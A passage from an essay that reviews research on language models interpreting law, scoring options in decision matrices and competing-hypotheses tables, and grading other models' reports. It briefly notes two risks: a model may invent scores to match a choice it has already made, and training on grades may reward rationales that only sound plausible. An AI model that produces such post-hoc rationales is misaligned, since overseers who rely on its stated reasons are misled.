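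These reruns used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how unstable current models are. Other studies have the same limit. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's interpretation, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. In *Beyond Words*, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with a federal appeals court about whether a text was ambiguous in four of eight cases. Random guessing would do as well on average, but eight cases are too few to conclude much.

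Grimmelmann and colleagues' second objection is that even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, this wouldn't show that they match how people understand a phrase. Similarly, a huge, careful survey of shoppers could give a consistent figure for the temperature of the sun, but it would measure what shoppers believe. Researchers could settle part of this dispute by asking people about the same phrases, as *Not ready for the bench* did, and repeating the comparison with newer models.

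Their third argument is that a legal opinion cannot be checked without knowing how it was produced, because part of its authority comes from a judge having reasoned in good faith from the law to the result. If a judge wrote a flawless opinion and then admitted to having picked the winner by a method unrelated to the law, nobody would accept the ruling. A mathematical proof, like a plan that passes VAL, can be checked without knowing where it came from, so a proof would be just as valid if the mathematician said it had come in a dream.

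This is a strong reason not to let a model decide a case in a judge's name. It is weaker in private arbitration, where the parties can agree in advance to an unusual procedure. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe Arbitrus.ai, a model-based system for such arbitration. Its developers had it rule on 100 invented disputes, and people checked that the authorities it cited existed, addressed the issues and resolved the dispute. Those checks are useful, but two opposite rulings could both pass them.

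Unikowsky's results fit Wang's first two categories. Agreeing with the Supreme Court is evidence that a model can predict rulings, and writing opinions that a skilled lawyer finds persuasive is evidence of a good rationale. Neither shows that the stated reasons produced the ruling. A model can write a persuasive opinion for either side if asked.

People may not want consistency from a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Posner suggests in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School) that this may be a weakness, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. Whether a judge should ever bend a rule out of sympathy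 is a question of values, so an accuracy score can't settle it.

Grimmelmann and colleagues do support some uses of models in law. A court could test whether a model finds clauses about where a lawsuit must take place by running it on contracts that experts have already labelled. A judge could also ask a model for the best argument against a draft opinion. The judge evaluates the argument, so it doesn't matter whether the model had authority to make it.

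### Do structured formats improve decisions?

People often ask a model to list the options, the evidence for and against each, and what would change its conclusion. A decision matrix does this with numbers. Suppose a firm that delivers to London can rent a depot there or keep sending trucks from Paris, and a model scores each option out of 10:

| | Weight | London depot | Trucks from Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
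| Low cost | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| Speed | 30% | 9 | 5 |
| Flexibility | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.9** | **6.9** |

Anyone can check the totals and see that the model scored both options on the same three criteria. They can also calculate what would change the conclusion. If flexibility keeps its weight of 20% and speed takes up the difference, the depot wins once the weight on cost falls below 37.5%. The manager can then consider whether cost should count for more than that. But the arithmetic can't show that 50% is the right weight or that the depot should get a 9 for speed, and a model that had already selected Paris could generate numbers to match.

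Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work, does something similar for questions of fact. The analyst lists the possible explanations and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each of them. Suppose the firm's deliveries have started arriving late:

| Evidence | Slower customs checks | Late loading in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks reach London two hours late | consistent | consistent |
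| Customers are complaining more | consistent | consistent |
| Trucks leave Paris on time | consistent | inconsistent |

Only the last row helps to choose between the explanations. Ten more complaints would make the table look more impressive but would not favor either explanation.

The method addresses a weakness in models, which tend to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis instead of evidence that could refute it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this tendency. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments to find which of several causes was responsible for a problem. They obtained a result that distinguished between the causes in 91% of sessions, but reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. The evidence was rarely hard to interpret, because in 97% of these sessions a single experimental change was enough to separate the causes.

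A table might make a model use such a result, since the model has to fill in every cell, but the model might also fill in a cell incorrectly. There is little evidence that these formats improve decisions, even for people. According to a summary of RAND's 2016 report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, most such techniques look sensible by design, but few have empirical support.

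Recent work with models has mostly measured other things:

- *Before the Action* (2026) gives models instructions for competing hypotheses, checks of assumptions and similar techniques, and has an evaluator compare the resulting hypotheses in pairs.
- *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that lays out rival judgements and their evidence in law, medicine and intelligence. Its evaluation consists of example scenarios and feedback from experts.
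- *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a randomized experiment with 976 managers, who worked on a business strategy alone, with GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, or with three structured assistants. It compares the managers' beliefs, the quality of their theories and their confidence.

The clarity of a theory and a manager's confidence are reasonable things to study, but improving either one doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. A trial could measure the quality of choices by using past decisions whose outcomes the researchers know and the participants don't.

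*Confirmation bias* (2025) did measure accuracy, comparing participants who saw a model's arguments for both possible answers to a question with participants who did not. Seeing both sides did not measurably improve accuracy overall. It did help when the model's own guess was wrong, though that finding came from an exploratory analysis. Arguments for both sides may therefore protect people from a model's mistakes while also leading some of them away from its correct answers. If so, whether the arguments help overall depends on how often the model is wrong.

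### Models as judges of open-ended answers

Few organizations can pay experts to read every report, so many have a second model grade them. The grades are useful only if someone has compared them with reliable grades on the same kind of work.

In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), several models judged whether company reports complied with international accounting rules, answering "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". When the consensus answer was "not complied", GPT-4.1 agreed 99% of the time. But it also answered "not complied" 47% of the time when the consensus was "not applicable", which shows a strong bias towards that answer.

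GPT-4.1's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, with an average gap of 81 percentage points between the two on 8,837 human-labelled items. If it was overconfident throughout, it was right on fewer than one item in five. A statistical correction reduced the gap to 51 points but could not remove it, because lowering a model's confidence doesn't correct its answers. The same correction reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap from 21.5 points to 12.3. All the models in this test are from 2025. Newer models may judge better, but an organization would have to measure that on its own documents.

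Specific criteria can bring a model's grades closer to those of experts. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) gave models a checklist for grading reports on computer-security alerts. Their grades matched those of veteran analysts more closely than grades from existing model-based methods did. This is evidence that models can apply the analysts' standards, but it doesn't show that reports with high grades help stop attacks.

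Grading can also make rationales less trustworthy if developers train a model on the grades, because the training rewards the model for giving reasons that sound plausible. Wang lists such rationales among the weaker accounts that a study of explanation must rule out.

An organization can test a judge most directly on the parts of a report that have right answers. It could take 100 sound reports, put one wrong figure or unsupported citation into half of them, and count how many of these errors the judge catches and how many sound reports it rejects. For matters of judgement, the best available comparison is with experts, who also disagree with each other. If two experienced doctors agree on 75% of treatment recommendations, a model that agrees with each of them 75% of the time is doing about as well as a third doctor would. A model that agrees with one doctor 95% of the time might only have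 learned that doctor's habits.
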